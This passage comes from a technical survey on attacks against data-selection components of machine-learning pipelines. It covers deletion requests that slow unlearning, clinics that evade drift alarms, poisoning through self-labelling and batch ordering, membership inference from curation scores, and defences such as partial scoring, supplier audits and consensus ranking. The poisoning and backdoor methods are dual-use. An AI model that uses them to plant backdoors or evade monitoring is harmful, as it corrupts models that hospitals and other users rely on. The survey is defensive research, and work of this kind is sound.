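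An attacker may be able to damage a model without poisoned data, by requesting deletions. *How Secure is Forgetting?* (2025) reviews attacks that search for the most damaging set of deletions, either in one batch or in a timed sequence. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) studied harmless but unusually informative examples, which poison detectors failed to flag on CIFAR-10. A developer can't reject such examples as malicious when they arrive, because they improve the model until their owner withdraws them.

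### Making deletion expensive

Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021), in *Hard to Forget*, attacked the cost of deletion instead of the model's predictions. Their target was an unlearning method for linear models that usually makes a quick, approximate update. Each update leaves a small error, so the system keeps a running upper bound on the total, β:

β ← β + γ‖X‖ ‖Δw‖ ‖XΔw‖

Here X is the remaining training data, Δw is the change in the weights and γ is a constant that depends on the loss function. When β passes a limit, the system retrains from scratch and resets β to zero. The limit is

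σε / √(2 log(3/(2δ)))

where σ is the amount of random noise added during training, and ε and δ set how closely the updated model must resemble a retrained one. More noise hides more error, so the system can process more deletions before it retrains.

The attacker makes small changes to its examples so that deleting them will move the weights as far as possible. It then submits the examples, waits for the model to train and asks for their deletion one at a time. The table shows how many deletions the system handled before it had to retrain.

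| Dataset | Ordinary examples | Attacker's examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (ten digits) | 71.6 | 18.5 | 74.1% |
| MNIST (threes and eights) | 132 | 8.15 | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 119 | 38.9 | 67.5% |
| Human activity sensors | 42.2 | 8.95 | 78.8% |

The attack hardly changed accuracy before the deletions, so testing the model wouldn't have revealed it. Unlike the attack in *Hidden Poison*, this one exploits the decision rule. The attacker shapes the data to push β past its limit, and what the model learns from that data doesn't matter.

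In the original test of the unlearning method, retraining took about 1,000 times as long as a quick update. If a quick update takes one unit of time, 132 updates followed by one retraining in the task with threes and eights would take about 1,132 units, or 8.5 per deletion. Under attack, the estimate rises to about 110 units per deletion, which is 13 times as long but still about a ninth of the time needed to retrain after every request. The method did worse with less noise in training. In one setting, the number of deletions between retrainings fell from 5.8 to zero, which removed the benefit of unlearning.

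The attacker doesn't need the victim's data. When Marchant and colleagues designed the examples with substitute data from the same source, the system handled 7.88 deletions between retrainings, compared with 8.15 with the real training data. Stronger regularisation (a larger penalty on big weights) made the system more resistant, raising the interval under attack from 8.15 to 512 deletions, but it lowered accuracy from about 95% to 92%.

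The experiments covered only linear models, because neural networks had no comparable guarantee of deletion. Methods that run for a fixed number of steps can't be slowed down in this way, but Marchant and colleagues warn that difficult examples might cause them to erase data only partly.

Storing less data could also reduce the computation needed for deletion. In *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025) use a selector to decide which examples a linear classifier needs to store, so that it has less to update when someone requests a deletion. They didn't design it to counter the attack in *Hard to Forget*, but an attacker would have to get examples past the selector before it could make deleting them slow. How hard that would be is untested.

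The method in *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) relies on a similarity score, and its guarantees assume that attackers can't craft data that distorts the score. The paper considers attackers who send malicious deletion requests, but it also leaves open what happens when they target the score.

### When engineers choose the data

If engineers repair a model by deleting the data they blame for an error, any poison they fail to identify stays in the training set. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) examines the case where developers have found only part of the poison behind a backdoor. Removing that part and retraining from scratch undid only 40.68% of the poison's effect, because the model learned the trigger again from the remaining poison. *Potion*'s own method, which edits the trained model, undid 93.72%. Full retraining is the best way to honour a request to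 erase known data, but it can be a poor repair when the list of bad data is incomplete.

An attacker could also try to shift the blame for a model's failures to honest suppliers. Engineers might rank training examples by their influence on a failure and delete the highest-ranked ones. A clinic that knew this could craft inputs that the model gets wrong and whose gradients resemble those of a competitor's scans, so that the competitor's scans would rank high. Published attacks on influence scores, covered in the discussion of payment, suggest that such rankings can be manipulated, but those attacks were designed to earn money, not to get data deleted.

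Engineers can also trigger a camouflaged attack themselves if they find the camouflage images suspicious and delete them without finding the poison.

The other two forms of repair have no well-known attack on their selection rules. Fine-tuning on failures resembles active learning, since a person reviews selected inputs and the model trains on them. An attacker could submit many similar failures to make one kind of error look frequent, which could use up the engineers' time or get the attacker's examples into the repair set. Against Arachne, an attacker would want failures traced to weights that other predictions also need. Arachne's search penalises changes that break correct predictions, but it can only check the inputs that the engineers give it.

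Most of the evidence on repair is therefore about deletion. Testing other kinds of repair would mean giving an attacker control of part of the failure log, then measuring which failures get repaired and how the repairs affect the model's other predictions.

### Provoking or hiding drift

Like the rule in *Hard to Forget*, a drift alarm triggers retraining when a number passes a limit. Suppose the hospital tracks the average brightness of its scans, on a scale where the reference data averages 0, and investigates when the monthly average moves more than 0.10 in either direction. One clinic supplies a fifth of the scans. If nothing else changes, that clinic can set off the alarm by shifting the average brightness of its own scans by slightly more than 0.5, since 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

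The clinic can also hide real drift. If the other clinics' scans have shifted by 0.15, the overall average shift is 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12, which would set off the alarm. The clinic can bring that average down to 0.09 by shifting its own scans by −0.15. The hospital then keeps using a model that no longer fits most of its patients. A detector that compares whole distributions, or monitors each clinic separately, would be harder to evade because it would detect the two groups moving apart.

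Slow changes can go undetected when the reference data is updated too. If the hospital compares each month only with the previous one, the average can move by 0.09 a month without triggering an alarm. At that rate, it moves by 1.08 in a year, more than ten times the limit.

Researchers have attacked this kind of rule directly. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) constructed data streams that drift without triggering common detectors. They designed the whole stream, but a clinic controls only part of one. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) studied the opposite danger, poisoned data that imitates drift so that the system adapts to a change that never happened. The attacks by Yang and colleagues on CADE and Transcendent, described earlier, hide individual malware samples from a detector. This keeps the samples from analysts, but an alarm based on the whole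 month's data may still go off.

A false alarm also helps an attacker less if hospital staff investigate before retraining the model. A clinic that provokes one wastes staff time and draws attention to its own scans. If the system instead retrains automatically on recent data, the clinic can choose when its data enters the model.

### Learning from confident guesses

Some systems let the model label new data itself and train on the labels it is most confident about. A typical rule keeps an example x if

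max pᵢ(x) ≥ τ

where τ is a cutoff such as 0.95, and uses the most likely class as the label. Active learning sends uncertain examples to a person, but this rule accepts confident ones without anyone checking them.

Carlini's attack on semi-supervised learning exploits this. To make the model put a target image in the wrong class, the attacker finds a labelled image of that class and creates a series of blends between the two, each slightly closer to the target. The attacker then submits the blends without labels. The model gives the first blend the same label as the labelled image, because the two look almost the same. Training on that blend makes the model more confident in giving the next one that label, and the label spreads along the series until it reaches the target.

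In a simplified example, suppose a model is confident enough to label a scan only if it lies within 1 unit of a scan that already has the same label. A scan labelled "normal" lies at 0, and the target, an unlabelled pneumonia scan, lies at 7. Without an attack, the model never labels the target because no other scan lies near it. The attacker adds unlabelled scans at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Following the same rule each time, the model labels the scan at 1 as normal in the first round, the scan at 2 in the second, and so on until it labels the target as normal in the seventh.

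In this toy case the attack exploits the selection rule, since each new scan sits just inside the limit. The real attack depends less on a cutoff. FixMatch, one of the training methods that Carlini attacked, has a confidence cutoff, but the attack also worked against MixMatch, which doesn't. The attack therefore mainly exploits self-labelling, and the cutoff only determines when each blend starts to affect training. Raising the cutoff might force the attacker to use more blends without stopping the attack.

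A replay buffer keeps a selection of older data. One common rule, reservoir sampling, gives every example seen so far an equal chance of being in the buffer. If the buffer holds 1,000 scans, a poisoned scan has a 10% chance of being in it after 10,000 scans and a 1% chance after 100,000. An attacker can raise their share of this buffer only by submitting more scans. Other buffers keep the most typical examples of each class, or those that are hardest for the model, and a supplier could design its data to meet those criteria. A poisoned scan that stays in the buffer would be used again in every later round of training. Researchers have studied poisoning in continual learning, but no well-known attack designs data to get into the buffer.

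### The order of training

Neural networks learn from small batches of data, and each batch moves the weights a little from where the previous one left them. The order of the batches can therefore change the result even when the data stays the same. For instance, a model might have one weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example it sees. Four examples have the value +1 and four have the value −1.

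| Order | Final weight |
|---|---|
| All the +1 examples, then all the −1 examples | −0.88 |
| All the −1 examples, then all the +1 examples | +0.88 |
| Alternating, starting with +1 | −0.33 |

Half-steps exaggerate the effect because real training uses much smaller steps and goes through the data several times. Random order normally keeps any one kind of example from dominating the end of training.

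*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) describes an attacker who can't change any image or label but sits between the stored data and the training program and decides which batch comes next. The attacker trains a substitute model alongside the real one, uses it to estimate the loss on each batch, and can then sort the batches, for example from low loss to high loss. A single epoch (one pass through the data) in a harmful order was sometimes enough to slow learning or undo earlier progress.

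The attacker could plant a backdoor without poisoned data by calculating the gradient that a poisoned batch would produce, then searching for ordinary examples whose combined gradient was similar. The developer could inspect every image in the training set and find nothing wrong.

In this attack, the attacker replaces the rule for ordering the data, so the attack exploits the training process rather than the rule. A data supplier couldn't normally do this, because it requires access such as control of the software that loads the data. That access would often allow simpler attacks too. Suppliers could influence curriculum learning, a rule some developers use that starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones. A supplier could try to make its examples look hard so that they come last, when there is less training left to overwrite their effect, though no well-known attack does this.

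### Does one insertion grow or fade?

When a model helps choose its next training data, inserting one bad example could make it easier to insert more. Let R be the average number of additional bad examples that each accepted one lets into the next round. If 100 get in during the first round, 100 × Rᵗ get in t rounds later. With R = 0.5, the total over all rounds approaches 200 and the attack dies out. With R = 1.2, the tenth round alone adds about 516, and growth continues until the supply of suitable examples runs out.

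Carlini's attack shows that feedback can spread an error, since each accepted blend makes the next one acceptable. But the chain of blends must already be in the data. In the toy example, each scan leads to exactly one more, so R is 1 until the chain reaches the target. The spread then stops unless other scans lie nearby. A model that labels its own data can also preserve an error. *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning* reported that ordinary self-training didn't remove a backdoor, but that adding strong random changes to the images during self-training largely removed it.

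Active learning tends to work the other way. Once a model has learned that a trigger means "normal", it becomes more confident about scans with that trigger, so a selector that picks uncertain scans is less likely to choose them. This may partly explain why almost all the poison in Zhi and colleagues' experiments got in during the first round. The final models still responded to the trigger, so a drop in poisoned scans in later rounds doesn't mean that the backdoor has gone.

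Training on an attacker's data can also help the defender if the data is correctly labelled, as it did for some of the malware detectors that Herzog and colleagues tested. The disguised malware carried no backdoor, so these detectors learned only to recognise the disguise. Clean-label backdoors are different because the attack relies on correctly labelled data.

Old poisoned data also becomes diluted as new data arrives. If the hospital adds 10,000 scans a month and trains on everything it has collected, 100 poisoned scans from the first month fall from 1% of the data to about 0.08% after a year. If it keeps only the last three months of scans, the poisoned ones drop out in the fourth month. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that dilution alone may be slow to weaken a backdoor, although further training on clean data did weaken one of theirs.

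Marchant and colleagues found that their slow-down attack forced the system to retrain somewhat more often as it processed more of the attacker's deletions. They think this happened because the attacker had designed its examples for a model trained only on clean data, and each deletion brought the real model closer to that one. The increase stopped after 500 requests, when no poisoned examples were left.

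None of these experiments measures R. To measure it, researchers could run two copies of the same pipeline for twelve simulated months, poison one of them once, and keep the later submissions identical. Any difference in how many bad examples the two copies select afterwards would come from feedback. The results so far suggest testing self-labelling first, because a model that labels its own data trains on its mistakes without an outside reviewer to correct them before the next round.

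## What selection reveals about private data

Selection can leak private information even when every supplier is honest. Suppose the hospital has 500 X-rays from patients with a rare lung disease. That is too few to train a good model, and the hospital doesn't want to risk a model memorising them, so it uses them as reference data instead. It collects millions of public images, scores each one by how useful it seems for recognising the 500 X-rays, and trains only on the highest-scoring images.

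Training a model only on public images chosen using patients' scans is meant to protect the patients, because the model can't memorise scans it never trains on. But the choice of images still depends on the scans. Gu, Kamath and Wu (2023), in *Choosing Public Datasets for Private Machine Learning via Gradient Subspace Distance*, proposed a related method that compares the gradients of private and public examples to find the most suitable public dataset. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *Curation Leaks*, tested whether an outsider could work backwards from the selected public data to the private data.

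Their attacks use membership inference, which means trying to determine whether a particular record was in a dataset, in this case the private reference set. Membership alone can be sensitive, since everyone among the 500 has the disease.

The usual measure of success is the true positive rate (the share of members the attack identifies) at a fixed false positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members). At a false positive rate of 1%, random guessing identifies 1% of members. AUC averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

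### Maximum and average

Wahdany and colleagues studied two scoring rules. The image-based rule gives a public image x its highest similarity to any image t in the private set T:

s(x) = max over t in T of cos(φ(x), φ(t))

Here φ(x) is the list of features that a neural network computes for x, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. TRAK, a data attribution method, estimates how much training on x would help with each private image. The second rule averages these estimates over all n private images:

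s(x) = (1/n) Σ over t in T of Φ(x)·G_t

where G_t is the gradient for private image t and Φ(x) is a rescaled gradient for x.

A maximum can expose one person more than an average does. Suppose the private set contains scans A, B and C, whose similarities to one public image are 0.90, 0.50 and 0.40.

| Private set | Highest similarity | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.90 | 0.60 |
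| Without A | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Without B | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Without C | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Scan A alone determines the maximum. An attacker who has a copy of A can calculate its similarity, 0.90, and see that it matches the published score. A published score below 0.90 would prove that A wasn't in the set. The published score of 0.90 reveals nothing about B or C, although the score for another public image might expose them.

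The average depends on all three scans, so removing A lowers it by only 0.15, compared with 0.40 for the maximum. This is still weak protection with so few scans. The seven possible private sets all have different averages, so an attacker with copies of A, B and C could identify the right set from one exact score. If A instead joined 999 scans with an average similarity of 0.45, it would raise the average by only 0.00045, and the attacker would have too many possible sets to check one by one.

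### Attacks on the scores and the selected images

The public pool in the experiments was CommonPool, with 12.8 million captioned images. The private images came from six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 (subjects such as animals and vehicles), Food101 (meals), RESISC45 (satellite images) and PatchCamelyon (tissue samples). The attacker knew the pool and the scoring rule, and had a list of candidate images, some of which were in the private set.

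The attacker's task is easiest when the developer publishes the scores, which Wahdany and colleagues say sometimes happens. Against the image-based rule, the attacker compares every candidate with every public image. A candidate gains a vote when its similarity to a public image matches that image's published score, and loses one when its similarity is higher, because its presence would have raised the score. In a test with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, an attack on the scores identified 98.4% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

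This rule exposes some people almost completely and hides others. In PatchCamelyon, 98.28% of the images had no effect on the scores because they weren't the closest match for any public image. The figure for STL-10 was 34.16%.

In one experiment, removing the most vulnerable 5% of the private images made more than 80% of the remaining images easier to identify. The removed images had determined the scores of 31.1% of the pool, and without them, other private images became the closest matches.

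In the main comparison, the attacks on TRAK scores did about as well as guessing. But with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, an attack identified every member at a false positive rate of 1%, and with roughly 24,000 images, another reached an AUC of 0.94. The number of candidates may explain the difference. Each score gives the attacker one linear equation about who is in the private set, and the gradients have 32,768 dimensions, so at most 32,768 of these equations are independent. That could be enough for 24,000 candidates, but not for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

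If a developer publishes only the selected images, an attacker can start by assuming that every candidate is in the private set, run the image-based selection and compare the result with the real one. Candidates that lead to the wrong public images being selected lose votes, and the attacker drops them and repeats the process. Wahdany and colleagues report that after about ten rounds, this recovered every member of the private set that had any influence on the scores. Against TRAK, the attacks on selected images again did little better than guessing.

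### Attacks on the final model

If the hospital releases only the trained model, the attacker has to plant images in the public pool beforehand. The models in this experiment were trained to match images with captions. For each candidate, the attacker looks for an image that resembles it but not the other candidates, then gives that image an unrelated caption such as "ratatouille". The image-based rule ignores captions, so the unrelated caption doesn't affect selection. If the candidate is in the private set, the planted image is more likely to be selected, and the model learns a weak association between such images and ratatouille, which the attacker can detect by querying the model.

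TRAK takes captions into account and would reject a wrong one, so the attacker keeps the correct caption and adds to it, as in "an image of an airplane and ratatouille".

With RESISC45 and 100 private images, the attack on the image-based rule identified up to 21.4% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. TRAK leaked more than the image-based rule when the private set was small, but its leakage fell sharply as the set grew. Leakage from small sets is a problem for the hospital, because developers are most likely to use private data as a guide when they have too little of it to train on.

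These rates may overstate how often a real attack would succeed. Training a model for every test would have taken too much compute, so Wahdany and colleagues counted an attack's planted images as detected whenever the selector chose them. They had checked separately that five planted images left a detectable signal, even among a million training images. Against TRAK, the planted images were also copies of the private candidates, so someone attacking the hospital this way would have to put patients' scans on the public web.

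### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a developer releases. A randomised method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outputs O,

P(M(D) in O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in O) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give more privacy. The definition also limits membership inference, because the true positive rate can't exceed e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. At a false positive rate of 1%, the limit is about 2.7% for ε = 1 and 7.4% for ε = 2. For ε = 10, the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing at that false positive rate.

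Wahdany and colleagues made three private versions of the scores. The first adds random noise to each similarity before taking the maximum. The noise has a standard deviation of

σ = (2/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

The second version averages the private images' features, adds noise to the average and compares each public image with the noisy average. Its noise is smaller by a factor of n. The TRAK version caps the length of each private gradient at C, averages the gradients and adds noise with σ multiplied by C/n. The table shows the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

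| ε | Highest similarity | Average features | TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 98.4% | 1.6% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 1.6% | 100% |
| 100 | 5.4% | 1.6% | 33.2% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

Leakage was close to the guessing rate at ε = 10, but this result applies only to the attack tested, which was calibrated on scores without noise. An attack designed for noisy scores might do better.

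The formula for the highest-similarity version sets the noise for one public image's score, but privacy losses add up when a developer releases 12.8 million scores that depend on the same private images. An ε for the whole list would have to account for all those releases. The two averaging versions avoid this problem because they add noise once and calculate every score from the noisy average.

Wahdany and colleagues don't report how much accuracy a model loses when it trains on images chosen this way, leaving that to future work. The size of the noise gives some indication. At ε = 10, the highest-similarity version adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.97 to similarities that range from −1 to 1, so the selection would probably be close to random. With 1,000 private images, the average-features version adds noise of only about 0.001 to each of 768 features. The total noise has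 a length of about 0.03, compared with 1 for each image's feature list. However, averaging gives an unusual private image little influence on which public images the selector picks.

Private data can be a useful guide when the developer makes the simpler choice of how much text to take from each source, instead of scoring individual documents. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) used private data to set these proportions for 16 public sources. It then fine-tuned some of the resulting model's layers on private Enron emails with differential privacy. At ε = 1, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was about 13% lower than with an equal mixture of the sources.

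### Candidates that the selector rejects

People may also want to hide that their data was in the pool. In *CoLA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of HIV screening, where taking part is sensitive even if the developer later discards the record. They tried to identify every item a selector had considered, including the rejected ones.

The attacker knows the selection method and runs it on many overlapping groups of images, counting how often it picks each image. On CIFAR-10, the attacker used these counts to identify participants with an AUC, averaged over nine selection methods, of 0.61 when the selector kept 20% of the data and 0.97 when it kept 60%.

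The count should help predict which participants were selected for training, because a selector tends to pick the same kinds of images each time. It is less clear how the count could distinguish participants from outsiders, since, as described, it uses neither the victim's model nor its actual selection. If both groups were random samples from the same source, the count couldn't separate them, so the high AUC may come from how the experiment arranged the data. A test could show whether it does by assigning images to the two groups at random and building the attacker's groups without using that assignment.

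### Leakage from data values

Payments can leak information too, because the value of one record depends on the others. If a second patient contributes a nearly identical record, the first patient's record usually becomes less valuable. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Threshold KNN-Shapley*, tested whether an attacker could use such changes to detect a record. They used KNN-Shapley, which calculates Shapley values for a classifier that labels each item by its K nearest neighbours. Across nine datasets and eight values of K, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.50 to 0.77, and most results were below 0.65. Wang and colleagues don't claim this attack was the best possible, and they warn that several data owners could learn more by comparing their values.

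Adding enough noise to protect ordinary KNN-Shapley values made them useless for finding wrong labels, so Wang and colleagues changed the classifier to use every neighbour within a fixed distance. A record's value depends on only three counts under this classifier: the size of the dataset, the number of neighbours and the number of neighbours with the right label. Adding or removing one record changes each count by at most one. Protecting the values therefore takes much less noise.

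| Dataset | Noisy KNN-Shapley, ε = 0.1 | New method, ε = 0.1 | New method, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2dPlanes | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phoneme | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| CPU | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Random sampling raised noisy KNN-Shapley's AUC for detecting mislabelled records to between 0.69 and 0.88, but took about 30 times as long as the version without sampling. The new method's guarantee protects the other owners' records, even if owners share their values. It doesn't protect the validation set, which plays the same role as the hospital's 500 private X-rays.

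Other valuation methods are harder to make private. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, point out that differential privacy limits the influence of any single record, which is what valuation tries to measure. In their test of influence functions, most scores were close to zero and a few were very large, so enough noise to hide the large scores overwhelmed the rest. They also warn that a privacy guarantee for telling each owner the value of their own record doesn't generally cover publishing everyone's values.

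TRAK has no general limit on how much one record can change its scores. The private version by Wahdany and colleagues avoids this problem by scoring only public images. The private images affect the scores only through their average gradient, and the developer can cap each image's contribution to that average.

### What the attacker must already have

These attackers must already have the private records they are looking for, as well as the public pool and the scoring rule. The image-based attacks also require the network that computes the features. The pool and the network were public in these experiments. If the hospital used its own unpublished network, an attacker couldn't calculate exact similarities, though an approximate copy might reveal something.

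An attacker can have a record without knowing which dataset it was in. A clinic might have an old X-ray of a patient who later went to the hospital, and learn from the attack that the patient has the rare disease. With exact image-based scores, the clinic would need only that X-ray. If the X-ray's similarity to some public image exactly equals that image's published score, and its similarity to every other public image is no higher than that image's score, the patient was almost certainly in the set. The attack on the selected images needs much more than one X-ray, because it reconstructs the private set from a list of candidates.

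The objection is also stronger when an attacker has a long list of candidates and little idea which of them are members. The attack on the final model has a true positive rate of 21.4% and a false positive rate of 1%. If half of 200 candidates are members, it correctly identifies about 21 of them and wrongly flags one non-member. If only 100 of 10,000 candidates are members, it still identifies about 21 but wrongly flags 99 non-members.

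## Defences for selection components

The simplest defence is to make part of the selection random, because an attacker can't tailor data to a random draw. How much this helps depends on where the developer adds the randomness.

The pool in the enrichment example has 10,000 records, 100 of them poisoned, and the budget is 1,500. Suppose the attack is now perfect, so the poisoned records hold the top 100 ranks. If the developer fills half the budget by score and half at random, this removes none of the poison, because the 750 places filled by score include all 100 poisoned records. Enrichment stays at its ceiling of 6.67, and the developer has given 750 places to records of only average value.

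The split works better against a clumsier attack. If the poisoned records were spread evenly over the top 1,500 ranks, it would admit about 50 by score and about four at random, for a total of about 54 instead of 100.

### Scoring only part of the pool

The developer can instead draw a random fraction q of the pool, score only those records and keep the best 1,500. A poisoned record now has to be in the draw before its score matters, so the average survival rate can't exceed q. Enrichment is the survival rate divided by b, which gives

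E ≤ q/b, for q between b and 1

This bound comes from the definition of enrichment, not from an experiment, and it holds on average for any selector. The perfect attack reaches it here:

| Fraction scored, q | Records scored | Poisoned records selected (average) | Enrichment | Share of scored records kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 6.67 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 50 | 3.33 | 30% |
| 0.25 | 2,500 | 25 | 1.67 | 60% |
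| 0.15 (= b) | 1,500 | 15 | 1 | 100% |

The last column shows the loss of efficiency. At q = 0.5, the selector keeps the best 30% of what it scores instead of the best 15%, so it accepts weaker records. At q = b, it keeps everything it scores, so selection is random. However, the developer scores fewer records, which matters when the scorer is a large language model. The loss in accuracy is probably small for large budgets, since random samples are clearly worse only when the developer discards most of the data. The hospital labels only 5% of its scans, so it could lose more accuracy, and scoring half of its pool would still allow an enrichment of 10.

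An attacker can respond by submitting twice as many records. With q = 0.5, enrichment stays at 3.33, but the number of poisoned records selected returns to 100. For a backdoor that needs a fixed number of examples, scoring half the pool therefore doubles the number of records the attacker must submit but doesn't block the attack. The developer also has to draw that half after submissions close, or suppliers could learn which of their records will be scored.

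Scoring only a random part of the pool does not protect records that an attacker wants to keep out. If images from a faulty scanner rank at the bottom of the whole pool, they will also rank at the bottom of a random half. The split budget works better against this attack because it gives each low-ranked record a 750 in 9,250 chance, or about 8%, of getting a random place. A developer who worries about attackers both getting records in and keeping them out needs both kinds of randomness.

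### Auditing suppliers

Ren and colleagues' defence against their own attack, called CONCERT, combines an audit of suppliers with a new ranking rule. Neither part needs labelled examples of the poison.

The audit tests whether the selector picks a supplier's records more often than chance would. If a supplier sent n of the N records in the pool, and the selector kept k records without favouring anyone, the probability that it kept exactly x from that supplier is

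P(X = x) = C(n, x) × C(N − n, k − x) / C(N, k)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x items from n. This is the hypergeometric distribution. The audit adds up the probabilities of the observed count and every higher count, and flags the supplier if the total is very small.

Suppose one supplier sent all 100 poisoned records, and the selector kept 90 of them. Random selection would keep about 15, and the probability that it would keep 90 or more is below 10⁻⁶⁰, so the audit flags the supplier.

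If the attacker instead splits the same records among 50 accounts with two records each, and 50 honest suppliers provide the rest of the pool, the strongest evidence against a two-record account is that the selector kept both records. This happens by chance 2.2% of the time, so it isn't proof in an audit of 100 suppliers, where flagging accounts on that basis would also accuse some honest suppliers. Holm's method, the stricter of the two corrections that Ren and colleagues use, flags nobody unless the smallest probability is below 0.05/100, or 0.05%, a threshold that no two-record account can reach.

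The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false accusations among the flagged suppliers. It would flag the accounts if about 45 suppliers had probabilities as low as 2.2%. With 90 of the 100 poisoned records selected, only about 40 of the attacker's accounts would have both records selected, so this audit would probably miss them too.

In Ren and colleagues' test, the audit lost much of its power with only six malicious supplier accounts. The Benjamini–Hochberg version detected 48% of attacks with false facts and 34% of attacks with insecure code, while Holm's version detected 29% and 17%. These rates are surprisingly low, because six accounts would each hold about 15 of the 93 insecure-code records, and if an account held nothing else, the chance of the selector keeping all 15 would be below one in a trillion. The accounts therefore probably mixed poisoned records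 with a lot of ordinary data, which suggests that attackers can hide from the audit by padding their submissions as well as by opening more accounts.

The audit can also flag honest suppliers, because it tests whether a supplier's data is average. Suppose one of the hospital's five clinics sends 2,000 of the 10,000 scans, and its patients have more complicated illnesses. By chance, about 100 of the 500 selected scans would come from that clinic. If the selector picks 130, the probability of a count that high by chance is under 0.1%, which is low enough for Holm's method to flag the clinic when all five are tested. Ren and colleagues accept this limitation and treat a flag as a reason for review. When they shuffled records among suppliers at random, so that no supplier had an advantage, Holm's version raised a false alarm in 2.9% to 5.1% of simulations.

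### Requiring two selectors to agree

CONCERT's ranking rule needs no information about suppliers. It takes the developer's usual selector and finds the available alternative whose ranking of the pool agrees with it least. Each record gets a percentile rank from both, with 0% the best, and the rule judges the record by the worse of the two:

g(x) = max(r₁(x), r₂(x))

The k records with the smallest g go into training. In this invented example, the budget is two records.

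| Record | Rank by quality | Rank by difficulty | Worse rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 1% | 70% | 70% |
| Honest A | 2% | 45% | 45% |
| Honest B | 10% | 20% | **20%** |
| Honest C | 25% | 15% | **25%** |

Selection by quality alone would keep the poisoned record and the honest record A, while the consensus rule keeps records B and C. The consensus rule removes the poisoned record because a record crafted for one selector often gets a mediocre score from another, but it also removes A, which only one selector scored highly.

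In Ren and colleagues' tests, using the worse of each record's two selector ranks lowered enrichment from 3.59 to 0.67 for false facts and from 6.67 to 0 for insecure code. The damage to the model's truthfulness fell by 75%, but with only one training run per condition. The number of insecure programs fell to zero in all three runs. Averaging the two ranks instead let seven insecure-code records through, because a very good rank from one selector can make up for a poor rank from the other.

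The defence also retained 96.2% of the original selector's high-value clean records in the false-facts test and 89.5% in the code test. Switching entirely to the second selector would have retained 51.4% and 60.1%, respectively.

Retention this high isn't guaranteed. If two selectors ranked records independently, the rule would have to accept records in the top 39% of both lists to fill a 15% budget, since 0.39 × 0.39 ≈ 0.15. An honest record in the original selector's top 15% would then have only a 39% chance of staying. The retention in these tests suggests that the selectors mostly agreed about clean data and disagreed about poisoned data, which may not be true of other pairs.

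The results also depended on having a second selector that ranked the poison low. In the code test, the only candidate was IFD, which had already rejected every insecure record. In the false-facts test, the rule chose AlpaGasus from three candidates, two of which strongly rejected false facts. The third, IFD, favoured them about as much as the original selector did. The rule would protect a developer much less if all the available selectors favoured the same poison. When Ren and colleagues compared partners, they found that an arbitrary pair isn't automatically safe.

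An attacker can work out which selector the rule will choose, so Ren and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the choice. This attacker generated up to 32 versions of each record and submitted the one with the best g. No insecure-code record was selected. With a weaker set of false facts, enrichment rose only from 0.44 to 0.56, compared with 1.64 under the original selector. The generator was again fixed, so a generator trained to satisfy both selectors remains untested.

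The second scoring pass took 0.97 hours on one H100 processor for about 5,500 records, compared with 0.07 hours for the original selector. Both use little compute compared with fine-tuning a large model.

### Mixing acquisition functions

Active learning can combine scoring rules too, by picking one at random each time it requests a label. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* notes that a mixture can be useful even without an attacker, because analysts often want labels for several purposes. Mixing rules also reduced the damage in the earlier test by Miller, Hu and colleagues, because fewer of the labels went to the attacker's samples.

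That result may not carry over to a system that labels in large batches. If the hospital divides its 500 labels evenly among uncertainty, unusualness and chance, the uncertainty rule still picks about 167 scans. An attacker with 50 poisoned scans at the top of the uncertainty ranking would get all 50 labelled. The split budget has the same problem, because a few top-ranked records need only a few places.

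A mixture of selection rules accepts a record that does well on any one rule, so an attacker who wants to keep a record out has to push it down every ranking. CONCERT requires a record to do well on both rules. This makes it harder to get data in, but it helps an attacker who wants to keep data out, such as the maker of a faulty scanner, because one bad rank is enough to exclude a record.

Zhi and colleagues suggest randomising or combining acquisition functions as a defence against ALA, but they didn't test either. They also suggest entropy regularisation, a training method that discourages overconfident predictions. This could change the model's overall uncertainty, but the selector would still rank scans from most to least uncertain, and an attacker with access to the model could still aim for the top of that ranking.

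### Checking the selected batch

Another untested proposal is to look for anomalies among the selected samples. A successful attack concentrates the poison in the selected samples, as ALA did in its first batch, so the poison is easier to find there than in the whole pool. A defender could compare each batch with a random sample of the same size.

As with uneven batches of labels, a difference can only indicate where to investigate. The check also assumes that the poisoned records share a feature that it measures. They would if they all contained the same trigger, but examples of insecure code with many different mistakes might not. The check would probably raise false alarms about clinics with unusual equipment or rare diseases, because their scans tend to form distinct groups.

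### Using selection to remove a backdoor

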